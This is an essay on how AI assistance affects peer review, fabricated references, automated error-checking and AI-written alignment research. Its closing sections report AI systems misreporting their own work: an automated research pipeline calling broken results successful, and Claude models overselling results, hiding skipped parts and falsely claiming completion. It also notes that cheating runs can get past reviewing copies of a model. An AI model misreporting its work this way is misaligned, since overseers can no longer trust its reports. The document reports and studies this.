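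The simplest way to estimate how AI assistance affects review scores is to compare reviews of the same paper. Russo Latona and colleagues did this for ICLR 2024 and found that scores in AI-assisted reviews were 0.14 points higher than in human reviews, on a scale from 1 to 10. This method controls for differences between papers, but not for differences between reviewers.

To test whether the higher scores affected acceptance, the study matched each paper that had one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had none. The matched paper had the same human scores, plus another human score in place of the AI-assisted one. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted score of 8 could be matched with a paper whose human scores were 5, 6 and 7. The acceptance rate was 3.1 percentage points higher for papers with an AI-assisted review than for their matches, and 4.9 points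 higher among borderline papers. Both results were statistically significant (p = 0.024), but not by a wide margin, and papers with similar topics and scores can still differ in quality.

Sharma and colleagues added reviews from ICLR 2025 and set aside one human review of each paper as a rough measure of its quality. Among the remaining reviews, AI-assisted ones scored papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human ones did when the set-aside score was 3 or lower. The difference almost disappeared for better papers.

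Reviewers who used AI seemed to favour AI-assisted papers largely because they were generous to weak papers, whether or not those were written with AI, and AI-assisted papers were more common among the weak ones. In the raw averages, they scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than other reviewers did, but human-written papers only 0.25 points higher. When Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, these gaps were 0.34 and 0.24 points, and the difference between them could be due to chance (p = 0.058).

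Reviewers who use AI seem to temper its judgments. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review ICLR 2025 papers by itself, it gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7, regardless of quality. Human reviewers who used AI still distinguished between strong and weak papers. GPT-4o is an old model, so current ones may be better at telling strong papers from weak ones.

Area chairs use AI too. Sharma and colleagues classified 49% of the area chairs' summaries at ICLR 2025 as AI-assisted. Papers with such a summary had about 24% higher odds of acceptance than others with similar scores. But when GPT-4o was given the reviews of 230 papers, it accepted 19% of them, while the chairs had accepted 47%. Chairs who copied a model's verdict would probably have accepted fewer papers, so the higher odds may be because more generous chairs are more likely to use AI.

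### A randomised test of the policy

ICML 2026 used random assignment, which controls for differences between both papers and reviewers. Among papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy, the organisers moved 1,686, chosen at random, to the conservative one. Kim and colleagues compared these with the 15,191 that stayed. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers that moved and 26.5% of those that stayed. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, respectively, on a scale from 1 to 6.

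The experiment tested the policy, though, and many reviewers ignored it. Pangram found AI involvement in 41% of sampled reviews of the papers that moved and 63% for the others, so the policy changed only about 22 reviews in every 100. If AI involvement raised a score by 0.14 points, as at ICLR 2024, the average under the permissive policy would rise by very little:

> 0.22 × 0.14 ≈ 0.03 points

The margin of error on the difference in scores is about 0.04 points, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

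The acceptance figures are more informative. Papers had nearly four reviews each, so those under the permissive policy averaged about 0.8 more reviews with AI involvement. If each of these reviews raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1 percentage points, the acceptance rate for those papers would have been about 2.6 points higher. It was 0.5 points lower, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points. This rough calculation suggests that the effect was smaller at ICML than at ICLR 2024. One likely reason is that much of the AI use the stricter policy prevented was polishing, which shouldn't change a reviewer's verdict.

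Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher. About half of the difference in ratings disappeared once Kim and colleagues controlled for length. An earlier NeurIPS experiment found that people rate a review higher when it is padded with useless text, so the ratings are poor evidence that AI made the reviews better. When Kim and colleagues instead compared randomly assigned reviewers on the same 940 papers, the reviews were again longer under the permissive policy, but the ratings didn't differ.

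### What AI-written reviews pay attention to

Two reviews can give the same score for very different reasons. Abdulhai and colleagues took about 9,000 papers from ICLR 2026 that had one fully human and one fully AI-generated review, and had a language model list the strengths and weaknesses in each. The AI reviews scored the papers 4.43 on average and the human ones 4.13. (The abstract of their article gives the gap as a full point, which these averages don't support.)

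Human reviewers were 58% more likely than AI to criticise a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to comment on its relevance. AI reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability. More attention to reproducibility would be welcome in empirical safety research, but less attention to relevance would be a loss, because a safety experiment can be reproducible and still have little to do with the danger its authors describe. AI-assisted reviews at the journal *Organization Science* also differed in emphasis from human ones.

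AI reviews also resemble each other more than human reviews do. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found a small difference among real ICLR 2026 reviews, present in all 21 subject areas, and a larger one in a simulation with 60 papers. In the simulation, the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrase in the real reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. A conference asks several people to review a paper because each may notice something the others miss, so it gains less from a second review that repeats the stock questions in the first.

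AI scores predicted ICLR's decisions less well than human scores did. For a random pair of papers, one accepted and one rejected, the average human score was higher for the accepted paper 82% of the time, and the average AI score 71% of the time. This doesn't prove that the AI scores were worse judgements of quality, because area chairs based their decisions partly on the human scores, and most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, which makes the human average steadier.

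Authors could exploit another weakness of AI reviewers without breaking any rule. The same article describes giving a language model a paper and an AI review of it, then asking for a rewrite. The AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average, even though nobody did any new research. An author who polishes a paper with AI may therefore gain more from an AI reviewer than from a human one.

### What acceptance tells a reader about a safety claim

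AI-assisted reviews have probably not changed the list of accepted papers very much. Even if the ICLR 2024 estimate of 3.1 points is right, it amounts to about 110 extra acceptances out of the roughly 2,260 papers the conference accepted. Readers who trusted accepted papers somewhat more than rejected ones in 2022 can still do so.

It is less certain that reviewers checked an accepted paper's argument. At ICLR 2026, at least 8,000 of the 19,490 papers, or two in five, had at least one fully AI-generated review among their three or four. Readers can't assume that every reviewer of such a paper worked through it, though that was never a safe assumption. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the researchers had inserted. No study here reports results for alignment papers alone, and reviewers who know that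 literature may be more careful or more overworked.

The reviews of accepted papers at these conferences are public, and they are more informative than the decision. Suppose a conference has accepted the paper about the probe that finds hidden passwords. A reader could check whether a reviewer asked if the probe was only detecting the length of the prompt, and whether the authors replied with a test on prompts of equal length. If the reviews contain both, it hardly matters whether a model helped write the question, because the answer is a new result. "How does the method handle larger models?" is also a fair question, but a reviewer could ask it after reading only the abstract.

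When a reviewer objects to a conceptual paper, its authors can usually respond only with more argument. Readers then rely on a reviewer to have followed the reasoning closely enough to judge whether the response works, and they can't tell from the score or the acceptance whether anyone did.

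## Does AI assistance hide errors or help to find them?

AI assistance does both. Language models have put a small but growing number of fabricated references into the literature, and they also find many real mistakes that human reviewers missed. The models are good at spotting a mistake that contradicts something else, such as a database entry or another number in the same paper. They seem much less reliable when every number is right but the experiment didn't measure what its authors say it measured.

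### Fabricated references

Language models can fabricate references, producing a believable title, author list and journal for a paper that doesn't exist. Fabricated references are the easiest AI errors to count because anyone can look them up.

Maxim Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers published from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). About nine in ten of the affected papers had one or two fabricated references, but a 2025 paper on urinary surgery had 18 among the 30 checked.

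*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from four archives. Some real references fail to match because of odd formatting or obscure sources, so the study used the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. The paper estimates that there were about 147,000 fabricated references in all of 2025.

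The two estimates for biomedicine differ by a factor of about 20. Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is 0.013% of references, compared with Zhao's 0.27%. The estimates probably differ mainly because Topaz's team checked only references with an identifier, such as a DOI, which invented papers often lack. Zhao's excess might also include some real works missing from the databases.

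Language models are very likely the main cause of the increase in fabricated references, though neither audit proves that a model invented any particular one. Zhao and colleagues found more fabricated references in papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI assistance, and in arXiv subfields where such signs were more common (a correlation of 0.44). The steepest rise began in mid-2024, well after authors had started using ChatGPT to edit prose. Zhao and colleagues think this may be because language models had by then become tools for finding literature. Topaz and colleagues also suspect paper mills, which sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts.

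Fabricated references also appear in papers at machine-learning conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with them at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three language-processing conferences, in 2024 and 2025. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the share of affected papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

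GPTZero, which sells a reference checker, found fabricated references in at least 53 of more than 4,000 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers, or about 1%, as Goldman reported in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (2026). But in *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) estimate that roughly 5% of NeurIPS 2025 papers have at least two. GPTZero's figure is a minimum because it counts only cases that a member of its staff confirmed. The higher figure comes from an automated tool, RefChecker, and includes real papers cited with badly wrong author lists.

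### Most alarms are false

Automated counts of fabricated references need checking by hand. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that a manual check of 464 suspicious references in papers on computing education confirmed only 30 as fabricated. *The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026) reports that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys of AI research could not be traced. However, 78.5% of those were real papers whose details the software had garbled while extracting text from the PDF. Only 48 of the 5,514 citations (0.9%) appeared to be entirely invented.

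Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checkers on 104 references, of which 33 had real problems, such as a wrong title or a work that nobody could find:

| Checker | Problem references caught (of 33) | Good references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
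| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the good references. False alarms would be a bigger nuisance in practice than in this test, because fabricated references are rare. At Zhao's rate for arXiv, 1,000 references include about four fabricated ones. If RefChecker performed as it did in this test, it would catch all four and wrongly flag about 500 others. The test used only three documents and counted small errors as problems, so the false-alarm rate could be much lower elsewhere. *Phantom References* also used a stricter definition and a second search, which should have removed many false alarms from its count.

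Most fabricated references get through despite the checkers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv pass moderation. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained after peer review. When Topaz's team finished its audit, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the papers it had identified, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. Some fabricated works now have entries in Google Scholar because other papers cite them, so a checker that searches there may mark them as real.

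### What can a reader infer from one false reference?

A false reference shows that nobody checked that line of the bibliography. People disagree about what else it shows. The NeurIPS board told *Fortune* that the content of papers with false references is "not necessarily invalidated", since an author might have given a language model a partial description of a real paper and asked it for a formatted citation.

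Jessica (2026) disagrees with the board in a sarcastically titled blog post, *Machine learning research is not serious research*. She would treat a fabricated reference like a fabricated experimental result, however it got there, because authors cite earlier work to support their claims. But she also tells a story that helps the board's case. A friend with a complete and correct reference list asked a language model to fix the formatting just before a deadline, and the model added a paper that didn't exist, with the friend listed as one of its authors.

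Conferences have mostly taken Jessica's side. ICLR treats fabricated references as a violation of its code of ethics. ACL rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference, after experts confirmed that each one cited nonexistent work. The authors may resubmit in the normal way.

A strict rule makes sense as a deterrent, since looking up a title takes seconds. A false reference is also a mild warning about the rest of the paper. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had fabricated references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones, even though moderators don't systematically check references, which suggests that false references often accompany other problems. But none of these audits tested whether papers with a false reference also contain more mistakes in their data or reasoning.

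The harm from citing a nonexistent article depends largely on the claim it is meant to support. If the paper about the hidden-password probe cites one for the statement that many researchers use probes, its results are unaffected. But if it cites one for the statement that probes of this kind don't respond to prompt length, the main objection to its experiment remains unanswered. Conceptual alignment papers are more vulnerable to the second problem because they often take premises from other work and have no results of their own.

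A reference can also be real but fail to support the claim it is cited for. Zhao and colleagues consider this problem more common than fabrication and harder to detect. Somebody has to read the cited article to find the mismatch, so a checker that only confirms the article exists will miss it.

### Checking a claim after a rewrite

AI assistance could also hide existing errors. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether rewriting a claim makes it harder for an AI model to check. Each claim came from a scientific paper and had two versions of a table or figure, one that supported it and one that the dataset's creators had altered to contradict it. The test set had 872 items. A language model rewrote each claim in five ways, such as correcting the grammar, making it more convincing to reviewers, or making it more cautious.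 Then 11 open-weight models judged whether the evidence supported the claim.

Accuracy didn't change significantly for most models. The clearest exceptions came from cautious rewriting. For example, Google's Gemma 4 31B judged both versions of the evidence correctly for 61.0% of the original claims and 55.7% of the cautious rewrites.

Confidence changed more consistently. Each model judged every claim ten times, and its confidence was the share of "supported" answers. When the evidence contradicted the claim, cautious rewriting raised this share by 2 to 9 percentage points in all 11 models. Grammar correction had little effect. Rewriting to convince reviewers slightly backfired, because six of the models became less likely to accept true claims.

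If a table shows that a probe found 38 of 50 passwords, the claim that it found 41 is wrong, but the claim that it found "roughly 41" might reasonably pass. A vaguer claim in a safety report is harder to prove wrong, for human readers as well, even if nobody intended that. Rewrites also sometimes changed the meaning. Four researchers checked a sample of rewrites and judged 82% of them consistent with the originals.

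These results are only partly reassuring about AI checkers. The models were fairly small, and several were poor at the task before any rewriting. The best got both versions of the evidence right for only 62% of the original claims. Comparing one sentence with one table is also much easier than following an argument through a whole paper, and researchers have shown that AI reviewers can accept convincing but unsound papers.

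Wu and colleagues didn't test people, and a tired reviewer on a sixth paper may rely on fluency far more than a model does when comparing a sentence with a table. Liao and colleagues' four readers understood polished and heavily qualified paragraphs equally well, but understanding a paragraph is easier than noticing a mistake in it. A direct test would be to plant the same errors in rough and polished versions of a paper and count how many each group of readers found. The difference might be small because people already miss so much, as in the experiment where only one review in 79 caught the planted flaw.

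### Searching published papers for mistakes

Language models can search for errors in far more papers than people have time to check. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. One copy of the model listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and claims that didn't match the results. A second copy then tried to remove false alarms.

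The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99% of papers. Most were minor, but 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 24% of the ICLR papers had at least one that might affect how a reader interprets or uses the results. Over half of the reported mistakes were mathematical. For example, a proof in one paper wrongly assumed that two graphs with the same overall summary must also have matching individual parts.

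To measure false alarms, the researchers examined 316 reported mistakes in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To measure misses, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of these on average:

| Type of planted error | Share found |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and formulas | 66.7% |
| Tables and figures | 61.9% |
| Text | 55.9% |
| Cross-references | 53.8% |

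If both rates held for all 2,500 papers, the true average would be six or seven objective mistakes per paper (4.7 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 6.5). This is a rough guess, because the researchers judged the checker's reports themselves and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

The number of reported mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. It also rose in the first ten pages alone, so longer appendices can't fully explain the increase. AI-assisted writing may have contributed, but so may more complicated papers or more hurried authors. Bianchi and colleagues didn't compare papers written with and without AI.

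GPT-5 is more than a year old, so current models probably find more errors. Even at these rates, the checker would be very useful to an author before submission. About five in six of its reports were right, and it could propose a correct fix for three quarters of the mistakes it found. It would be much less useful as evidence that a paper has no errors, since it missed two in five of the planted ones.

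### AI reviews at a real conference

Reviewing a whole paper takes more judgement than looking for objective mistakes. For its 2026 meeting, AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes the system, which examined each paper in five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run code to test calculations and search the web for related work. It then criticised and revised its own review. The reviews took less than a day in total, cost under $1 a paper, and gave no score or recommendation.

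Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and the conference's senior reviewers and chairs. On a scale from −2 to +2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors, and 0.61 points higher for raising points they hadn't considered. But they also thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Some complained that the system misread equations and tables.

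Among reviewers and chairs, 47% agreed that the AI had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

These are opinions from people who chose to answer, and nobody checked how many of the reported errors were real. Authors liked the AI reviews more than reviewers did, possibly because an AI review couldn't recommend rejecting their paper. Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on published papers with planted weaknesses, and it found substantially more of the weaknesses than a plain request for a review did.

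ICLR had tried a more limited use of AI in 2025, in a randomised trial with about 20,000 reviews. The AI gave feedback to reviewers, who still did the reviewing themselves. The trial was designed to measure the quality of reviews rather than whether reviewers found more errors, and a reviewer can make a vague comment specific but still overlook a flaw in a proof.

### Agreeing with experts

Another way to judge an AI reviewer is to compare it with human experts. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research, mostly in economics and social science, and publishes their reports and ratings. It often evaluates working papers that no journal has accepted, which makes it a closer match for alignment research than most journals. *Just Ask the Model* compares ratings of 60 papers by The Unjournal's experts with ratings by GPT-5 Pro, which received the same instructions. On overall quality, the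 model's ratings matched the experts' about as closely as the experts' ratings matched each other.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts often disagreed with each other, and a model can match their level of agreement while still missing a serious flaw. The evaluations were also public, so the model might have seen some of them in training. The project's plan, *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025), proposed a later test on papers whose evaluations weren't yet public.

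*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in machine learning. It combined several AI reviewers with different instructions, such as one focused on theory and another on experiments. The combined system matched ICLR's decision to accept or reject for 81.8% of 1,963 papers, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. The AI reviewers were good at checking facts and covering the literature. They were weak at judging whether a method was new or a theoretical contribution was worthwhile, and a conceptual alignment paper may have only its theoretical contribution to judge.

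### When nothing in the paper is inconsistent

The paper on the hidden-password probe reports that the probe found 41 of 50 passwords, or 82%. The arithmetic is right, the table matches the text, and every reference exists. But if prompts with a hidden password were longer than the others, the probe may have been detecting length. A checker looking only for inconsistencies would miss this problem because the paper doesn't contradict itself.

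Safety research can often go wrong in this way because researchers want to measure things like honesty or deception but have to settle for something they can count. For instance, a test of honesty might count false answers, but a false answer may be due to a lack of knowledge rather than dishonesty. Reviewers therefore have to ask what else could have produced the same numbers.

Bianchi's 60% doesn't cover such flaws, because the team told the checker to ignore experimental design. The AAAI system did examine design, and the weaknesses planted to test it included some in the evaluations. AI reviewers can therefore probably find some measures that don't capture what the authors claim, especially when the problem is well known. An AI reviewer could easily ask about prompt length. However, the AAAI system had trouble judging which problems mattered most, and Abdulhai and colleagues found that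 AI reviews commented less on relevance than human reviews. If the question about prompt length is eleventh in a list of fifteen, after a complaint about axis labels, the authors may not realise that their main result depends on the answer.

### Is checking still expensive?

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026), a NeurIPS position paper, argues that AI has made papers easy to write but not comparably easy to verify. Producing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, which kept many bad papers out. To verify a paper, a reader has to find its main claims, locate the evidence for each, work out the unstated assumptions, and check that the evidence supports the claims. Every careful reader has to repeat this work.

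Some checks are already cheap. Russinovich and colleagues checked references for about $0.04 a paper, so checking all 19,525 submissions to ICLR 2026 would cost under $800. AI reviews like AAAI's would cost less than $20,000 for the same papers. By comparison, the Alignment Journal plans to pay human reviewers $500 to $2,000 per paper.

Someone still has to sort the real mistakes from the false alarms. If Bianchi's checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes in each of the 5,355 papers that ICLR accepted, it would produce about 25,000 reports, including over 4,000 false alarms. At ten minutes each (an invented figure), sorting them would take one person 4,200 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Each paper's authors could sort their own reports in less than an hour, and they know best what they meant to write. So it makes sense for authors to run these checks before submission, as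 long as the conference doesn't rely on them to report a mistake that would get their paper rejected.

Ma argues that better AI won't be enough, partly because each paper has to be verified separately, while better writing tools let one person produce many more papers. This limit applies to human judgement but not to the automated part of verification, since AAAI's system reviewed nearly 23,000 papers in less than a day.

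Ma's stronger reason is that careless authors and paper mills can exploit any system that rewards papers for looking plausible. They could, for example, run the same checker as the conference and fix only what it finds. Their references would exist and their sums would add up, which is an improvement. But a clean report would be weaker evidence that the rest of the paper was done carefully, as polished prose already is.

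Deciding whether the evidence supports the conclusion still takes a lot of work. Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that lists its claims, evidence and assumptions separately and shows which depend on which. A reader could then check one link without reconstructing the whole argument. In the probe paper, "the probe does not respond to prompt length" would appear as an assumption with no evidence attached, and a reviewer would see the gap at once. This would be especially helpful for conceptual alignment work, where fluent prose can easily hide a missing step. But the authors would have to think of prompt length to include it, and a language model could produce a plausible blueprint that leaves it out.

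## What does AI-written alignment research look like so far?

The documented cases range from forum posts based on meaningless measurements to training methods, invented by AI systems, that passed tests those systems had never seen. The writing is fluent in nearly every case. The research has held up best where people defined success in advance and gave the AI system no access to the test.

### Newcomers with a breakthrough

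In 2025, LessWrong's moderators started getting posts from first-time users who described discovering an "emergent, recursive process" while talking to a language model. The text looked AI-generated. Raemon, a moderator, estimated in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 such users arrived each day. A colleague's count suggested about eight a day, up from less than one. A reader asked several chatbots where to publish this sort of material, and all of them suggested LessWrong.

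Later that year, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) addressed a wider group of people whom a language model had wrongly convinced that they had made a discovery. They typically have no peer-reviewed publications in the field, which is often physics, mathematics, AI or consciousness. They supply the idea, and the model may write code for it or express it mathematically. Only the model has checked the work, and it may have told them that their doubts show the discovery is real.

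The post proposes three tests, in this order:

1. Give the work to a leading model from another account, with its memory turned off and without saying whose work it is. Decide beforehand how much weight its answer will get.
2. State a specific, quantitative hypothesis, publicly record what it predicts, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong.
3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, publish it with the data, and politely ask for feedback.

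The first test is quick, but its result depends on the model. A commenter tried it on their own "crank-flavored" essay, which argued that ageing is largely a defence against cancer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro called the essay masterful. Claude Opus 4.1 gave it 7 out of 10 for validity but only 2 out of 10 for novelty, because biologists had studied the idea for decades.

The second test is much harder to game, but another commenter objected that it would exclude a lot of real science, such as work that explains existing results. eggsyntax mostly agreed, but worried that people who had been fooled would assume any exception applied to them. Conceptual alignment research would often need such an exception. For example, nobody could have tested the AI debate proposal experimentally in 2018.

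### The code runs, but the measure means nothing

Eight months after his first complaint, Raemon reported that posts about awakened chatbots had become much rarer and that more of the AI-written submissions looked like machine-learning research. The writers often say that they aren't experts but have spent months running experiments with ChatGPT. Raemon guesses that the code may well have run, but that the writers then tested the altered model with simple questions whose answers don't mean much. The moderators disagreed about whether a couple of these posts were legitimate.

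An invented abstract shows how this can happen:

> We ablated the self-suppression direction in the residual stream of a 7-billion-parameter model. Self-model expression rose from 10% to 70% (n = 20), which suggests that training suppresses a latent self-model.

A language model passes a set of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Ablating a direction means removing one component of those numbers. Researchers do this routinely, and a language model can write the code for it.

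The "self-suppression direction" is less well supported. Suppose it is the difference between the model's internal activity when it denies being conscious and its activity when it discusses the weather. That difference might represent denial, the topic of AI, or just the word "no". Calling it "self-suppression" assumes one interpretation without any evidence for it.

"Self-model expression" is the share of times the model answered "yes" to "Are you aware of yourself?" The model said "yes" 2 times out of 20 before the change and 14 times out of 20 afterwards. But a model that had become less able to say "no" would give the same result. The author could have checked for this by asking a question whose answer is clearly "no", such as "Are you a bicycle?" If the altered model also said "yes" 14 times out of 20, the experiment measured a tendency to say "yes". Removing a few random components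 would also have been a useful check, since any damage might have had the same effect.

In plain words, the abstract's finding is that the model answered "yes" more often after the author damaged it. Few readers would conclude from this that the model has a hidden self. Yet they would find no inconsistencies in the abstract, because the percentages are right and the standard terms are used correctly. Readers used to be able to assume that someone who could write "ablated a direction in the residual stream" knew enough to think of the bicycle question.

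### The joke about Apple's paper

More experienced readers can also mistake AI-written text for serious research. In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on puzzles above a certain complexity. Alex Lawsen responded with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written partly by Claude Opus 4, which he listed as an author under the name "C. Opus". It attributed the collapse to the experiment's limits on answer length and its use of puzzles that had no solution. The comment was about reasoning rather than alignment, but it appeared on arXiv, as many alignment papers do.

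The rebuttal spread quickly. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not?* presented it as a new paper co-authored by a reasoning model. By 16 June, Kellogg (2025) was telling readers on Bluesky that it was a joke, though he added that it had found real problems with Apple's paper, including an impossible puzzle. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus, who was defending Apple's paper against its critics, pointed to multiple mathematical errors in the rebuttal. The Decoder reported that Lawsen, too, had called it a joke filled with errors.

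The correction didn't reach everyone. *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025) reported on 21 June that another response had appeared that week, with an abstract that called the joke a "compelling critique" by "Opus and Lawsen".

Nobody had to check the comment's mathematics before it went online, and people noticed the errors only after it had gone viral. Its mix of good and bad arguments probably helped it spread, because a reader who checked the impossible puzzle would have found that the comment was right about it and might have trusted the rest. Lawsen had meant it as obvious satire. According to the account Kellogg quotes, he realised his mistake when a researcher told him about regularly having to review conference submissions of about the same quality.

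### Four attempts to automate a paper

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a more deliberate attempt to have AI do research. Trehan and Chopra built six agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks) to cover the stages from finding an idea to outlining a paper. The agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Code handled most of the programming and the drafting. The system generated ideas by combining pairs of published papers, and four ideas went on to experiments.

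| Idea | What happened |
|---|---|
| Cooperating with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi | The coding model wrote a bare prototype and kept returning to an abandoned software library. |
| Planning in unpredictable environments by searching through possible futures | Training was too slow, so Claude Code replaced the search with a simpler method. The test was so easy that the new method and the baseline both got near-perfect results. |
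| Teaching a model about the world from an image model's perceptions instead of raw pixels | The code passed zeros in place of real rewards, and the baseline performed 95% below established results. |
| Detecting jailbreaks from inconsistent answers | The detector failed. The system investigated why, and a conference accepted the paper. |

The fourth idea was the simplest to carry out because it only required collecting and analysing answers from existing models, without any training. By then Trehan and Chopra were choosing ideas more for feasibility than for novelty.

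A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to answer a request it should refuse. The idea was that a jailbreak creates a conflict between the model's safety training and its tendency to follow instructions, so repeated answers to the same prompt should vary in meaning. The detector measures this with semantic entropy. It collects several answers, groups those with similar meanings, and calculates:

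> H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of answers in each group. If five answers consist of two refusals, two harmful answers and one evasion, H is about 1.52 and the detector raises an alarm. If all five are refusals, or all five are harmful, H is 0 and the detector raises no alarm.

The detector missed 85–98% of the harmful prompts. The paper attributes 73–97% of these misses to the "Consistency Confound", its term for well-aligned models refusing in almost the same words every time. It concludes that stronger alignment can make this kind of detection worse.

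This depends on what counts as a miss. If a model refuses a harmful prompt five times out of five, the jailbreak has failed and there is no harmful answer to stop. The paper still counts the prompt as one the detector should have caught. That makes sense for a company that wants to identify users who attempt jailbreaks, but less sense for the original idea, which was to flag a conversation before a harmful answer reached the user.

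Suppose, using invented figures within the reported ranges, that the detector misses 90 of 100 harmful prompts, and that the model consistently refuses 72 of those 90. Among the other 28 prompts, the detector misses 18, or 64%. That is still poor, but much of the high failure rate came from cases where the model behaved safely. A model that refuses more often will also produce more of these "misses", even if the detector is no worse at catching harmful answers.

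### How it got accepted

Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. One human expert and two of the three AI reviewers rated the jailbreak paper a borderline accept. The third AI reviewer gave it a strong accept and identified no significant weaknesses. The paper also passed a code audit.

The reviewers valued it as a clear negative result. According to Trehan and Chopra's summary of the reviews, they criticized the small number of models, the simple baselines and the version of semantic entropy used, but didn't question whether a refused prompt should count as a miss. A code audit wouldn't catch that problem either, because the code can correctly calculate a number that readers misunderstand.

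The paper's hypotheses also changed. The system first predicted that semantic entropy would beat a simpler baseline on a set of prompts called JailbreakBench. When detection failed, it wrote seven new hypotheses, the first of which was that semantic entropy would do worse than simple baselines on JailbreakBench. Investigating a failure is good practice, but confirming that prediction on the same benchmark adds little. The new hypotheses about a second benchmark provided better tests.

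On the conference's form, Trehan and Chopra attributed at least 95% of their paper's experimental design, execution and writing to AI. But people selected the idea, noticed degenerate outputs that the system had not flagged, and did two rounds of editing with Claude Code, the second to tone down overoptimistic claims. These corrections may have been a small part of the work, but without them the reviewers would have read a more misleading paper.

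### Reports that are better than the results

The other attempts produced overoptimistic reports too. The forum version of *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports that the system described broken results, including an error of exactly zero, as "successful hypothesis validation". Drafts claimed to be the first of their kind whatever the results were. The agent that evaluated the experiments did catch some serious problems, such as Claude Code abandoning the planned search. According to Trehan and Chopra, the system tended to stress good signs and ignore basic problems because evaluations relied on report files from the experiment stage instead of the raw logs.

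These were 2025 models, but similar complaints continued into 2026. In April, Ryan Greenblatt reported in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't. In one small project, he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published paper and test some extensions. It often skipped substantial parts and didn't mention this in its report.

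A second copy of the model can review the work, and Greenblatt found that this helps in straightforward cases. But the reviewer can believe a misleading report, sometimes even when it has been told exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Runs in which the model cheats may achieve less and still look better, so a good review can be a surprisingly weak sign of progress.

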